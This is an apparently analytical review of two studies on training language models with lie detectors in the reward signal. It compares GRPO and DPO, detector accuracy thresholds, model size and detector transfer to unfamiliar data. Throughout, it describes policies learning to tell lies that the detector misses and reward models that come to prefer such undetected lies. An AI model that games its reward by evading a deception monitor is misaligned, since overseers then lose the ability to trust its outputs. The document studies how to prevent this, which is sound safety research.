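Accounting for the size of the class closes part of the gap. Missed lies are more common at the lower TPR, and the last column of the table adjusts for this. The share of lies that the reward model identifies as missed by the detector rises from 4.2% to 16.5%, also an almost fourfold increase. The close match is probably a coincidence, since a policy need not lie in proportion to this share. But the share does affect how often a policy that is still exploring gets rewarded for a lie.

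Suppose that early in training a fifth of the policy's responses are lies of the same kinds as those in the dataset. GRPO samples eight responses to each prompt. At a TPR of 70%, nearly a quarter of these groups would contain at least one lie that the reward model identifies as having escaped detection, compared with about one group in fifteen at 88%. Each such lie tends to score above its group's average, so GRPO makes similar lies more likely and the next round of samples contains more of them. This feedback can turn a moderate difference in the share of groups containing such lies into a very large difference in how often the policy lies. That would explain the abrupt change, though Cundy and Gleave did not test this explanation.

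With unlimited data, the categorical reward model and the ordinary one would arrive at the same scores, but with limited data the categorical one learns faster. Policies trained with the categorical model became honest only when the detector's true positive rate was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. A reward model that learns more from the same labels therefore seems to need a more accurate detector.

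This comparison is the closest either study comes to testing the reward model's role directly, because it changed only the reward model and kept the labelling scheme the same. Its weakness is that the 60% figure comes from the appendix. If the ordinary reward model's policies change at 70–75%, as stated in the main text, the difference between the two reward models nearly vanishes. Cundy and Gleave also say that the categorical model generally leads to more deception at a given TPR, which makes the direction of the difference believable, though not its size.

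### From the reward model to the policy

Cundy and Gleave could not measure recall clearly for their ordinary reward model. Its training fixes only the differences between scores, so no particular score corresponds to a reward of 2. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the problem by looking only at the order of the scores. They took lies that the detector missed and honest responses, and calculated the probability that a random missed lie scores higher than a random honest response. They call this the reward model's deception preference AUC. Above 0.5, the reward model tends to favour missed lies over the truth. (They defined a missed lie by one fixed threshold throughout, so that runs with different training thresholds could be compared.)

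When the detector's TPR was higher, the reward model had a weaker preference for missed lies, and when that preference was weaker, the trained policy showed less undetected deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated the correlation between the reward model's preference and undetected deception separately for each model. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama models and from 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen models. Squaring these figures shows that, in a linear fit, the preference accounts for about 27% of the variation in deception in the weakest Llama result and 88% in the strongest Qwen result.

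A correlation like this can arise even if the reward model has no effect on the policy's deception. The TPR varied from run to run, and anything else it affects would also correlate with that deception. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' procedure, the detector also influences the final model through the reference model, although they write that it does so only through the reward model. When the detector misses more lies, more lies end up in the reference model's training data, and the KL penalty then keeps the policy close to that model.

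They checked whether the reference model mattered. For each of fourteen groups of experiments, they fitted a regression that predicted the policy's undetected deception from the reward model's preference for missed lies and the reference model's own undetected deception. Both coefficients were positive in every group. In twelve groups, the two effects were statistically indistinguishable in size, although some groups had so few runs that only a huge difference would have shown up. In the other two, the reward model's effect was clearly larger.

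So the reference model's honesty matters, but it probably isn't the main route by which the TPR takes effect. In most groups the two predictors were almost uncorrelated, which would be surprising if changes in the TPR were driving both of them strongly. Cundy and Gleave also found that their reference models lied at much the same rate whatever the TPR, even though the share of lies among the chosen responses changed a great deal. The reward model remains the better explanation of why the detector's accuracy had such a large effect under GRPO. (DPO, which has no separate reward model, gave a much gentler slope from the same labels.)

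### Why 90% is not a general threshold

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector with a true positive rate above 90%, measured on data like those the policy will be trained on. They expect the detector's accuracy to matter on other datasets too, but they don't expect policies to become deceptive at the same level of accuracy.

The point differed between studies even on the same dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on DolusChat and found that deception rose more gradually as the TPR fell than in the earlier study. At a TPR of 70%, their policy lied in 57.5% of its responses when judged with the earlier study's instructions, while the earlier policies lied in more than 85%. They attribute the difference mainly to how they controlled the KL penalty and to training the reward model for two passes over the data instead of four. The shorter training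 fits the explanation above, since a reward model with less training may learn less about what the detector misses.

The figure also depends on what counts as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues wrote new instructions under which leaving out important details can count as deceptive, and by that standard the same policy lied in 74% of its responses. The two sets of instructions gave different verdicts on 33 responses. A person who labelled these without seeing either verdict reached the same verdict as the new instructions on 28. By the stricter standard, roughly 10–20% of responses from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models still contained undetected deception when the detector's TPR was 90% or more. These policies were mostly honest, but not honest enough for a developer who needs a model that rarely misleads anyone.

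Then there are the rewards, which Cundy and Gleave chose to represent the labellers and Hollinsworth and colleagues kept. If a missed lie earns U, a truthful response T and a caught lie F, the average lie is worth less than the truth when

TPR > (U − T) / (U − F).

With rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the break-even TPR is one third. It would be 60% if labellers liked convincing lies more and U were 4, and about 8% if the penalty for caught lies were harsher and F were −10. But a developer who trains on comparisons can't make up for a poor detector with a harsher penalty, because the preference labels record only which response won. Once a caught lie loses every comparison, making the penalty harsher changes nothing, so the break-even point in the labels can't fall below about 32%, compared with 38% now.

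The TPR also doesn't measure which kinds of lies the detector misses. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of lies. If the first misses them at random, every kind of lie is equally likely to be missed, and a policy can't do better than the average lie, which earns −0.4 points. If the second misses every lie of one recognizable kind and catches the rest, the reward model has 11,700 examples of that kind to learn from, and a policy that learns to tell only those lies earns 2 points each time. A linear probe is more like the second detector, since its misses depend on features of the response.

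The amount of data probably matters for a similar reason. A dataset ten times as large as DolusChat would contain as many missed lies at a TPR of 99% as DolusChat does at 90%. If a shortage of these examples protects the policy, a developer with more preference data would need a more accurate detector. A reward model that learns from fewer examples would also require a more accurate detector, and Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples.

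Finally, a TPR is measured on a particular set of lies, and the policy may tell different ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two Llama models write their own deceptive responses, usually by instructing them to deceive. The models produced some without that instruction, 271 of 2,979 for the 8B model and 122 of 2,928 for the 70B model. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the 8B model's uninstructed lies and 2% of the 70B model's. At those rates, the average lie would earn 1.73 points for the 8B model and 1.94 for the 70B model, so training would favor lying even if the policy learned nothing about the detector.

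Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The spontaneous lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful response did, so some of the misses may be responses whose labels are debatable. Even so, a developer who measures the TPR only on lies that a model was told to tell could believe it is above 90% when it is below one third for the lies the policy is inclined to tell.

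## Why learning from fixed pairs produced fewer lies

Cundy and Gleave trained policies with GRPO and with DPO from the same reference models and preference labels. The DPO policies lied in fewer than 25% of their responses at realistic true positive rates (TPRs), and this share rose gradually as the TPR fell. The GRPO policies lied in more than 85% of their responses once the TPR dropped below about 75%. In one DPO run with a TPR of 82%, the policy lied on 15 of 100 test prompts.

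For a prompt with a chosen response c and a rejected response r, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(c)/π_ref(c)] − β log[π(r)/π_ref(r)] ),

where π is the probability that the policy gives a response and π_ref is the reference model's probability for it. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only those two responses appear in the formula, so DPO affects every other possible answer only indirectly, through whatever the network generalizes from the pair.

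### The exploration argument

Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples eight answers to the same prompt, so any difference in their scores must come from the answers themselves. It can then reinforce whichever way of lying scores best. DPO has only one truthful response and one lie for each prompt, so it can't compare two lies about the same facts. When the lie is preferred, the reason could be its wording, its subject or the random draw that produced the label. DPO can still learn that lies are preferred more often when the detector misses more of them, which would explain the gradual rise.

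To support this, they compare the DPO policies with a policy that lies as often as the labels mark the lie as the preferred response. They calculate that this policy's rate of lying would fall linearly from 73% at a TPR of zero to 5% at a TPR of 100%. The DPO policies were much closer to this line than the GRPO policies.

The line should end at 12%, not 5%, because the chance that a flagged lie wins was miscalculated. On the corrected line, the labels favor lying 23% of the time at a TPR of 82% and 18% of the time at a TPR of 90%. The policies lied less often than that. The DPO policy at 82% lied 15% of the time, and those at 90% lied less than 10% of the time.

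DPO's objective does not lead to this line anyway. A model that imitated the chosen responses would follow it, but DPO amplifies the majority preference. Suppose DPO could distinguish lies from truthful responses, but could not distinguish the lies the detector missed from those it caught. At a TPR of 70%, lies would be chosen over truthful responses in about 30% of the pairs. With β at its default of 0.1, fitting that rate exactly would divide the policy's odds of lying by about 4,000. A fully trained policy that could not tell which lies the detector missed would therefore hardly ever lie.

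The actual DPO policies still lied sometimes, so they had not reached that point either. The original Llama model lied in 22% of its responses, not far from the 15% in the DPO run. DPO may have changed the model's honesty less than GRPO did, so its policies may have been honest partly because the original model was. Cundy and Gleave caution that their starting models had already been trained to be honest and that other models might give different results.

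### Why sampling helps without adding information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same optimum for any number of preference pairs, however few of the possible responses they cover. The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. Scarce data would then affect both methods equally. In practice, it can produce a gap between them only because training is imperfect and the two methods generalize differently from the same pairs.

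They also point out that sampling from the policy creates no new information about what raters prefer, because the reward model scores the samples using only what it learned from the original pairs. This is a problem for the exploration argument. Like DPO, the reward model is trained on only one lie per prompt and has to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the prompt. GRPO's eight samples help only if the reward model has already partly separated the two, and Cundy and Gleave's explanation depends on the assumption that it has.

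Swamy and colleagues argue that reward models succeed more easily because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They tested this on text summarization, using DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The online version took the same number of gradient steps as the offline version, but its win rate was about 10–12 percentage points higher across the amounts of preference data they tried.

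They then tested cases where online training's advantage should disappear. With two-word summaries, which are about as simple to write as to judge, online training gained at most about one point. It gained nothing when the reward was word overlap with a human-written summary. A judge has to know that summary to score the overlap, and a model that knows it can copy it. These results are the most persuasive evidence for their explanation, although two-word summaries also leave less room for improvement.

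If Swamy and colleagues are right, online training should have a large advantage in SOLiD. The detector is a weighted sum of activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the reward model starts as a copy of the same network, so it already computes the features that the detector uses. The reward model only has to recognize lies that the detector would miss, while a DPO policy has to learn to write them token by token. Swamy and colleagues did not study deception, so this application of their argument is untested.

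When training is imperfect, the range of responses in the data also matters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the whole range of responses, while online reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage. If the data contain no examples of some highly rewarded kind of response, DPO gets no direct signal to produce it, but an online method may find it by sampling.

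The lies that earned the most reward in Cundy and Gleave's experiments may have been of this kind. When they ran the detector on a deceptive GRPO policy's answers, the distribution of scores differed from those of both the truthful and the deceptive responses in DolusChat. The policy had apparently learned to tell lies that were rare or absent in the dataset. A model trained with DPO could have learned them only by generalizing from lies that other models had written.

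*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much sampling can help in a simplified mathematical model. In its version of on-policy DPO, the policy writes new responses in each round and an oracle labels them according to the true preferences. The number of labels needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for offline methods, which only use samples from the starting policy. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 can therefore take a hundred times as many labels offline, but only about twice as many on-policy. On-policy training is faster because each improved policy writes more informative examples for the next round.

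This result does not directly explain the GRPO runs, because their reward model stayed fixed and no new responses were labelled. It applies better to a developer who repeatedly collects the policy's latest responses, runs the detector on them and creates new preference labels. Each round would add information about what the detector misses. Even if every round used DPO, this procedure could teach a policy to evade the detector faster than the GRPO runs did.

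### Other differences between the runs

The DPO and GRPO training procedures differed in several ways besides sampling, although Cundy and Gleave write that any difference between the resulting policies is "purely due to algorithmic differences" because both methods had the same prompts and labels.

| | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses used to train the policy | Fixed pairs from DolusChat | Eight new answers per prompt |
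| Passes over the preference labels | 2 | 4, by the reward model |
| Updates to the policy | about 460 | about 590 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
| Additions to the basic method | Label smoothing, imitation of chosen responses | Entropy bonus, penalty for unfinished answers |

(The numbers of updates follow from the reported batch sizes, counting each sampled answer as one GRPO episode.)

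Label smoothing is the easiest of these to rule out. It trains the policy as though each label had a 5% chance of being wrong, which makes the policy's preferences less extreme. If training fitted the smoothed labels exactly, a missed lie's lead over the truth would shrink from 1 point to 0.89, but the lie would still be preferred. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 5% smoothing to train their reward models, yet their policies were more deceptive when the detector's TPR was lower.

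The imitation term is a more likely explanation. It adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, with a weight of 0.2, which pulls the policy towards responses already in the dataset and makes it harder to adopt a new style of lying. Imitation would also make lying increase gradually as more of the chosen responses became lies, as it did with DPO.

The amount of training could also matter. GRPO's reward model went through the labels four times and the DPO policy twice, so the reward model had more opportunity to learn what the missed lies had in common. The DPO policy was not obviously undertrained, though, since it had nearly as many updates as the GRPO policy and twice the learning rate.

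GRPO's entropy bonus encourages exploration by rewarding the policy for keeping its word choices unpredictable. If the bonus increased lying, that would support Cundy and Gleave's general explanation. It would also mean that some of the lying came from an optional setting rather than from on-policy training itself.

Finally, the two methods may have moved their policies different distances from the reference model, even with the same β. To see whether the penalty was keeping the DPO policies honest, Cundy and Gleave varied β at a TPR of about 90%. The policies lied in less than 10% of responses at every value, including extremely small ones, with no clear trend. Cundy and Gleave take this as further evidence of a fundamental difference between on-policy and off-policy training.

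The test is weak because β also had little effect on GRPO at that TPR. β strongly affected GRPO at a TPR of about 70%, but the DPO sweep did not include that rate. The sweep shows that DPO stays honest with a weak KL penalty when the detector is accurate, but not whether it would with a less accurate one.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would be online DPO with Cundy and Gleave's reward model. For each prompt, the current policy would write eight answers, the reward model would rank them, and DPO would train on the best and worst. The label smoothing and imitation term would stay the same. If lying rose to GRPO's level at a TPR of 60–70%, that would show that sampling from the current policy was responsible for the difference between the two methods. If lying stayed below 25%, the cause would more likely be DPO's loss or its added terms.

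A second run could have the reference model write all the answers before training, then use the reward model to choose the pairs. DPO would then use the reward model's judgments, but the policy couldn't learn from its own successful lies. A third run could use the original pairs but drop the imitation term and train for four passes. Stopping every run at the same KL divergence from the reference model would prevent a policy from looking honest only because it had changed less.

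Another test would need no further training. DPO's implicit reward for a response, β log(π/π_ref), measures how much training has raised the response's probability relative to the reference model. Researchers could check how often a held-out missed lie has a higher implicit reward than a truthful response, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did with reward model scores. If the existing DPO policies prefer missed lies as strongly as the reward models did, they learned which lies escape the detector but not how to write them. If they show no such preference, they never learned which lies escape.

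Other research suggests that a model trained with online DPO would lie about as much as one trained with GRPO. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and offline DPO much worse than either, on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Cundy and Gleave used. *Humanline* (2025) cites a finding that PPO, the on-policy algorithm GRPO is based on, performs about as well as offline DPO when it trains on a fixed set of responses. None of these comparisons measured lying, but in them performance depended more on where the responses came from than on which loss was used.

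Evidence for the honesty gap still seems to come only from Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their policies with CISPO, an on-policy variant of GRPO, so their larger study did not test the gap again. Doing so would not take much compute, since a complete GRPO experiment took Cundy and Gleave about 16 hours on two H100 processors.

### The performance cost of fixed pairs

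Cundy and Gleave recommend off-policy algorithms for training with lie detectors. But when models trained with DPO were honest, they failed to maximize the reward defined by the labels, which was higher for undetected lies than for the truth. The weakness that kept DPO from finding those lies could also keep it from finding better honest answers. DolusChat does not measure answer quality, so the experiments could not detect that loss.

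Lanchantin and colleagues give an idea of its size. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for following general instructions, where a reward model scored the responses. Their offline DPO used responses that the starting model had written before training. Every ten training steps, the semi-online version updated the model that wrote the responses, while online DPO updated it at every step.

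| Training method | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval, % win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval, and about a quarter of it on Arena-Hard. A developer who chose fixed pairs to reduce lying might likewise give up roughly half to three quarters of the benefit of preference training.

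Online training is not always better, though. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO raised the average score of EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual language model, by about 0.6 on Danish tasks, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to the online policy exploiting biases in an external reward model, which offline DPO used only once, to label a fixed dataset. Using fixed pairs may therefore sacrifice little performance when the reward model is unreliable. Training with lie detectors is closely similar, because fixed pairs again give the policy fewer chances to exploit scoring errors.

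Sampling only occasionally may not protect honesty. In the mathematics experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues also tried updating the response-writing model only once every 100 steps, and it scored 58.9% on Math500, as high as fully online DPO. If this is enough to find better solutions to mathematics problems, it may also be enough to find lies that the detector misses.

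## Larger models and detectors used on unfamiliar data

Cundy and Gleave ran their GRPO experiments on models of at most 8 billion parameters, and they trained each detector on the same dataset as the policy. A developer may want to train a much larger model for a task with no labelled lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested SOLiD under both conditions. Undetected deception fell as the models grew, but detectors used on unfamiliar data flagged many more truthful responses as lies, in some cases about half.

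### Undetected deception across model sizes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion, using CISPO, the variant of GRPO. With the same KL coefficient, models of different sizes can move different distances from their reference models, which would make the sizes hard to compare. The researchers therefore adjusted the coefficient during each run to keep the KL divergence close to 0.15. To fit the 405B model on one machine with eight processors, they stored its frozen weights at 4 bits per number. This lower precision made no noticeable difference when they tested it on the 8B and 70B models.

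With a detector TPR of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses for the 1B Llama model to 14% for the 405B model. To check whether such declines could be due to chance, the researchers used the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which compares each run with every run of a larger model and counts how often the larger model has the lower rate. If size made no difference, that would happen in about half the comparisons.

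For Llama, the decline was significant at all five TPRs tested, from 60% to 99%, but the evidence at the low end is weak. The p-value there was 0.041, which would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests, and the result depended on the 405B model, which was trained with only one random seed. At TPRs of 80% and above, the p-value was at most 0.003 even without the 405B model. The Qwen results were noisier, with a clear decline at TPRs of 90% and 99% (p < 0.001) but no significant trend at 70% or below.

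The test shows that the rate tends to fall as models get larger, but it doesn't show at which sizes. Most of the decline seems to have come between 1B and 8B. At TPRs of 90% or more, the 8B and 70B Llama models had rates of roughly 10–20%, so the 405B model's 14% is within the range of these much smaller models. Each run's rate was measured on 200 test prompts, so the 14% figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. These results give little reason to expect that an even larger model's rate would be far below 14%.

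The larger models were also more honest before any of this training. The smallest models gave deceptive responses about 80% of the time and the largest less than 20%. Training with an accurate detector therefore seems to have reduced deception much more in the small models than in the large ones. The 405B model's low rate after SOLiD training may be due less to the training than to the rate already being low before it.

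GPT-4o, the judge, probably counted some of the small models' mistakes as lies. It was told to call a response deceptive if the response tried to make the reader believe something that the context did not support. In one test prompt, a wellness program has reduced staff stress by only 15%. The 1B Llama reference model replied that the program had not achieved "the desired 15% reduction", and GPT-4o classed this as deceptive, though it looks more like a misreading. In another, the smallest Qwen model disclosed a data breach but made up the number of farmers affected. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that smaller models tend to invent content. A model that reads its context more accurately will get a lower deception rate even if it is no more honest.

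### How size can help and hurt

Hollinsworth and colleagues could not predict the direction of the trend before running the experiments, because a larger model changes several parts of the procedure at once.

The detector is more accurate on larger models. Cundy and Gleave measured AUCs of 0.981, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995 for probes on Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probe on the 1B model therefore ranks a lie below a truthful response in 1.9% of random pairs, compared with 0.5% for the probe on the 70B model.

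This improvement does not directly explain the decline in deception, because the comparison between sizes holds the TPR fixed. A better detector reaches the same TPR with fewer false alarms, which experts correct in standard SOLiD anyway. It can still lower the measured rate of undetected deception by catching more of the finished policy's lies. A developer who fixed the false positive rate instead of the TPR would gain more from a larger model, because its detector would catch more lies.

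Larger reward models learned more from the same labels about what the cheap labellers liked, as Cundy and Gleave had expected, and this worked against honesty. At TPRs of 80% or less, larger reward models had a significantly stronger preference for lies the detector missed over truthful responses. At 90% and 99%, the preference showed no significant trend with size.

The effect may stop there because the larger reward models had too few missed lies to learn from. A detector with a TPR of 80% missed about 11,000 lies in the preference data, and one with a TPR of 90% missed only half as many.

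Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the overall decline to larger reference models lying less, which offsets the reward models' growing preference for lies. If that is right, the decline depends on large models being fairly honest before this training. A large reference model that often lied would not offset the reward model's preference for lies. The experiments also did not include reasoning models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

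### The earlier study found no trend

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size, though results varied a lot between runs. Models of all three sizes had low deception rates at TPRs above 90%, and their deception rates followed similar curves at intermediate TPRs.

Neither paper establishes why the two studies' results differ. The first study's lack of larger models probably isn't the reason, because most of the decline in the second study seems to fall between 1B and 8B, the range the first study covered. The change in how the researchers controlled the KL penalty is also an unlikely cause, since Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with a fixed coefficient and got very similar deception rates. Their stricter judging instructions are not an obvious cause either, because the old and new instructions gave largely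 the same results for the smallest untrained models. Other possible causes include the shorter reward-model training, the missing entropy bonus and noise in the first study, which used as few as two seeds per setting.

### Detectors that learn from other models' writing

Other models wrote the responses in DolusChat, so a detector for a Llama model is trained on lies that Llama read but did not write. A model's activations may be different when it writes a lie itself. Cundy and Gleave did not test this, but they pointed out that a developer might have to use other models' lies, because a model that rarely lies may produce too few to train a detector.

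To test it, Hollinsworth and colleagues had the 8B and 70B Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat prompts. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against the original prompt. If either half of a pair was missing, the model tried again, up to ten times, and about 90% of prompts eventually produced a verified pair. This is on-policy data in the sense that the model to be trained wrote it, although most of the lies were written on instruction. (The paper puts the uninstructed share of the lies at 27–29% in one appendix, but the counts in another give 9% for the 8B model and 4% for the 70B model.)

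They then trained detectors and policies on each combination of the two sources.

| Responses used to train the detector | Responses in the preference data | False alarms | Deception of the 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | DolusChat | Fewest at both sizes | Lower |
| DolusChat | The model's own | Most at both sizes; over half of truthful responses at 8B and high TPRs | Higher |
| The model's own | DolusChat | Nearly as many as the worst case at 70B | Lower |
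| The model's own | The model's own | About as few as the best case at 70B, up to a TPR of 90% | Higher |

Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that a developer who trains a policy on its own responses should train the detector on them too. The main benefit of matching the data is fewer false alarms, which reduces the cost of expert reviews. The deception rates do not support the advice. At 8B, policies trained on DolusChat responses were more honest than policies trained on the model's own responses, and using a matching detector did not close the gap. At 70B, the four combinations of policy and detector training data were mostly too close to tell apart.

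A matching detector also does little for the lies that matter most, which are those a model tells without instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated how often the detector scored such a lie above the truthful answer to the same prompt, where 50% is chance. For detectors trained on DolusChat, the figure was 54% for the 8B model and 53% for the 70B model. Training on the model's own responses raised this to only 61% and 72%. For instructed lies, the figures were between 90% and 100%. Most of the training lies were instructed, so even the matching detectors had few examples of uninstructed lies.

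### Why a small loss of accuracy causes many false alarms

On the models' own responses, the detectors had AUCs of 0.94 at 8B and 0.98 at 70B, compared with the 0.993 that Cundy and Gleave reported on DolusChat. The difference matters a great deal at a high TPR, even though the AUCs look close, because the threshold has to be low enough to catch all but the lowest-scoring lies.

A simple model shows how quickly the false alarms grow. Suppose the scores of truthful responses follow a bell curve, and the scores of lies follow a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards by d standard deviations. Then

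AUC = Φ(d/√2) and FPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(TPR) − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| AUC | FPR at a TPR of 90% | FPR at a TPR of 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.993 | 1% | 13% |
| 0.98 | 5% | 28% |
| 0.94 | 18% | 55% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 70% |

Real scores do not follow these curves exactly, but the first row is close to what Cundy and Gleave measured for their detector. In the third row, a detector with an AUC of 0.94 can flag more than half of truthful responses if the developer sets it to catch nearly every lie.

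### Detectors borrowed from other datasets

A developer with no labelled lies for a task could train a detector on a public dataset instead. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried two datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts. MASK has 1,000 examples in which a model is under pressure to lie, such as a customer service assistant whose employer doesn't want to admit a battery defect. Each example has a true and a false statement. TrueFalseFacts is much simpler, with 612 short statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy", half of them true and half false.

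When detectors had the same TPR on DolusChat, policies trained with the borrowed detectors had undetected deception rates close to those of policies trained with a DolusChat detector, particularly for larger models at TPRs of 90% or more. This similarity is partly expected. Detectors with the same TPR miss the same share of lies, and standard SOLiD corrects the false alarms, so the two sets of labels favor lying equally often. The labels can differ only in which lies the detector misses, so the result shows that the borrowed detectors' mistakes were no easier to exploit than the DolusChat detector's.

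The false alarms were much more frequent. In a summary of the study, Hollinsworth and colleagues give the false alarm rates at a TPR of 90%, with curves for the 70B Llama and 32B Qwen models. The table uses these rates to show how many of every 10,000 truthful responses experts would review. The last column is for the case where one response in ten is a lie, so experts would also review 1,000 correctly flagged lies.

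| Model | Detector's training data | FPR | Truthful responses sent to experts | Share of all reviews spent on truthful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 30 | 3% |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 370 | 27% |
| Llama | TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 1,400 | 58% |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 190 | 16% |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 4,300–6,700 | 81–87% |

If each review takes five minutes, an expert would spend two and a half hours reviewing truthful responses with Llama's DolusChat detector, and between 358 and 558 hours with Qwen's MASK detectors.

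At Qwen's rates, a developer would need fewer expert reviews by checking responses at random than by using the borrowed detectors. With the rewards used in these experiments, random checks remove the advantage of lying once experts read a third of all responses, or about 3,700 of 11,100 here. The borrowed detectors would require 5,300 to 7,700 reviews. The Llama detectors would still save work, requiring 1,370 reviews for MASK and 2,400 for TrueFalseFacts.

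Even these figures assume that the developer can choose a threshold that catches 90% of the lies in DolusChat. That requires labelled lies from DolusChat, and a developer borrows a detector because such labels are missing. A threshold chosen on MASK could give a very different TPR on the new task, and the developer would have no way to notice. Experts could solve this problem by labelling a few hundred responses from the new task, but those labels could also train a detector directly, since Cundy and Gleave's probe needed only 300 examples to reach a TPR of 80%.

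The kind of lie in a detector's training data also affected how many false alarms it produced. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained two additional detectors on different parts of MASK. The first detector's data included cases in which a model denies facts that its instructions contain, which is also how most DolusChat lies work. The second detector's data instead included cases in which a model repeats a false claim after a user challenges it, and this detector consistently produced many more false alarms. The policies trained with the two detectors were about equally deceptive.

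The researchers also tried to make detectors transfer better by adding a question after the response asking whether it was truthful, with "Yes" as the model's answer. They then read the activations at that answer, which were meant to reflect the model's assessment of its own honesty more than the subject of the response. For Llama, this improved the AUC slightly on MASK and greatly on TrueFalseFacts, and the main tests on both datasets used it. For Qwen, it made detectors somewhat worse on every dataset, so a developer cannot assume that a fix found on one model family will work on another.

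Cundy and Gleave had been more optimistic about unfamiliar data. They rewrote one lie from DolusChat in casual English, in Russian and in verse, and their detector scored every version above 0.999. But because the test included only lies, it could not reveal the main problem in the later experiments, which was that the detector classified truthful responses as lies.

### Relying on flags without experts

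SOLiD-Defer simply penalizes every flagged response, so false alarms take up no expert time. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether this method is safe when the detector is set to catch nearly every lie.

In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, SOLiD-Defer gave results similar to SOLiD's at TPRs between 50% and 90%, and its policies were mostly honest between 80% and 90%. Deception rose again above 90%, and one policy trained at a TPR of 95% lied much more than the others. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms, which become common at such high TPRs, may have given the reward model useful information about the detector.

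Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this rise. For the 8B and 70B Llama models, the two schemes left similar amounts of undetected deception at TPRs of 90% or more, and the results were noisy at lower TPRs. One reason is that the detector produced few false alarms. Even with a threshold that caught every lie, the 8B model's detector flagged only 10.3% of truthful responses, so SOLiD-Defer left the rewards of the rest unchanged.

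A better test of Cundy and Gleave's explanation uses a detector with many false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran SOLiD-Defer with a detector trained on MASK. At a true positive rate of 99%, this detector flagged roughly half of the truthful responses for the 8B model. The resulting policies had about as much undetected deception as those trained with standard SOLiD.

The preference labels help to explain why so many detector errors did so little damage. When the detector flags both responses in a pair, each is equally likely to win, but when it flags only the lie, the label still favors the truthful response. If the detector's errors on the two responses are independent, the truthful response wins about 69% of all pairs at an FPR of 50% and a TPR of 99%, compared with 87% under standard SOLiD. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a different hypothesis, which they did not test. Plainly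 honest responses may earn higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, which would push the policy towards honesty.

These results make it less likely that false alarms caused the rise in the first study, since the second study had far more false alarms and no such rise. With so few runs, the single deceptive policy at 95% may have been a fluke. However, the second study does not prove that the schemes are equivalent. Hollinsworth and colleagues report no statistically significant increase in deception, but with 200 test prompts per policy, they would usually miss a difference of five percentage points between two policies.

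They also give inconsistent advice about false alarms. In their summary, they warn that SOLiD-Defer matches SOLiD only while the false positive rate is low, and that the two could stop matching on unfamiliar data. In their experiment with the MASK detector, the two still matched at a false positive rate of about 50%. But they ran that experiment only on Llama models, and Qwen's false positive rates approached 100% at the highest true positive rates. With a false positive rate that high, SOLiD-Defer would give nearly every response the same reward, so the preference labels would contain almost no information about honesty.

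## How to tell an honest policy from an undetected one

The deception rates in both SOLiD studies come from GPT-4o, which labels each of the policy's responses as deceptive or not. The lie detector then scores the same responses to show which lies would have gone undetected. Either measurement can make a policy look more honest than it is.

### What the judge counts as a lie

Cundy and Gleave show GPT-4o the policy's response and the whole prompt, including the information the assistant has reason to hide. GPT-4o answers "truthful" or "deceptive". They checked 100 responses from three trained policies and disagreed with GPT-4o on nine. On review, they decided that three of the nine were their own mistakes, so GPT-4o's true accuracy may be closer to 95% than to 91%.

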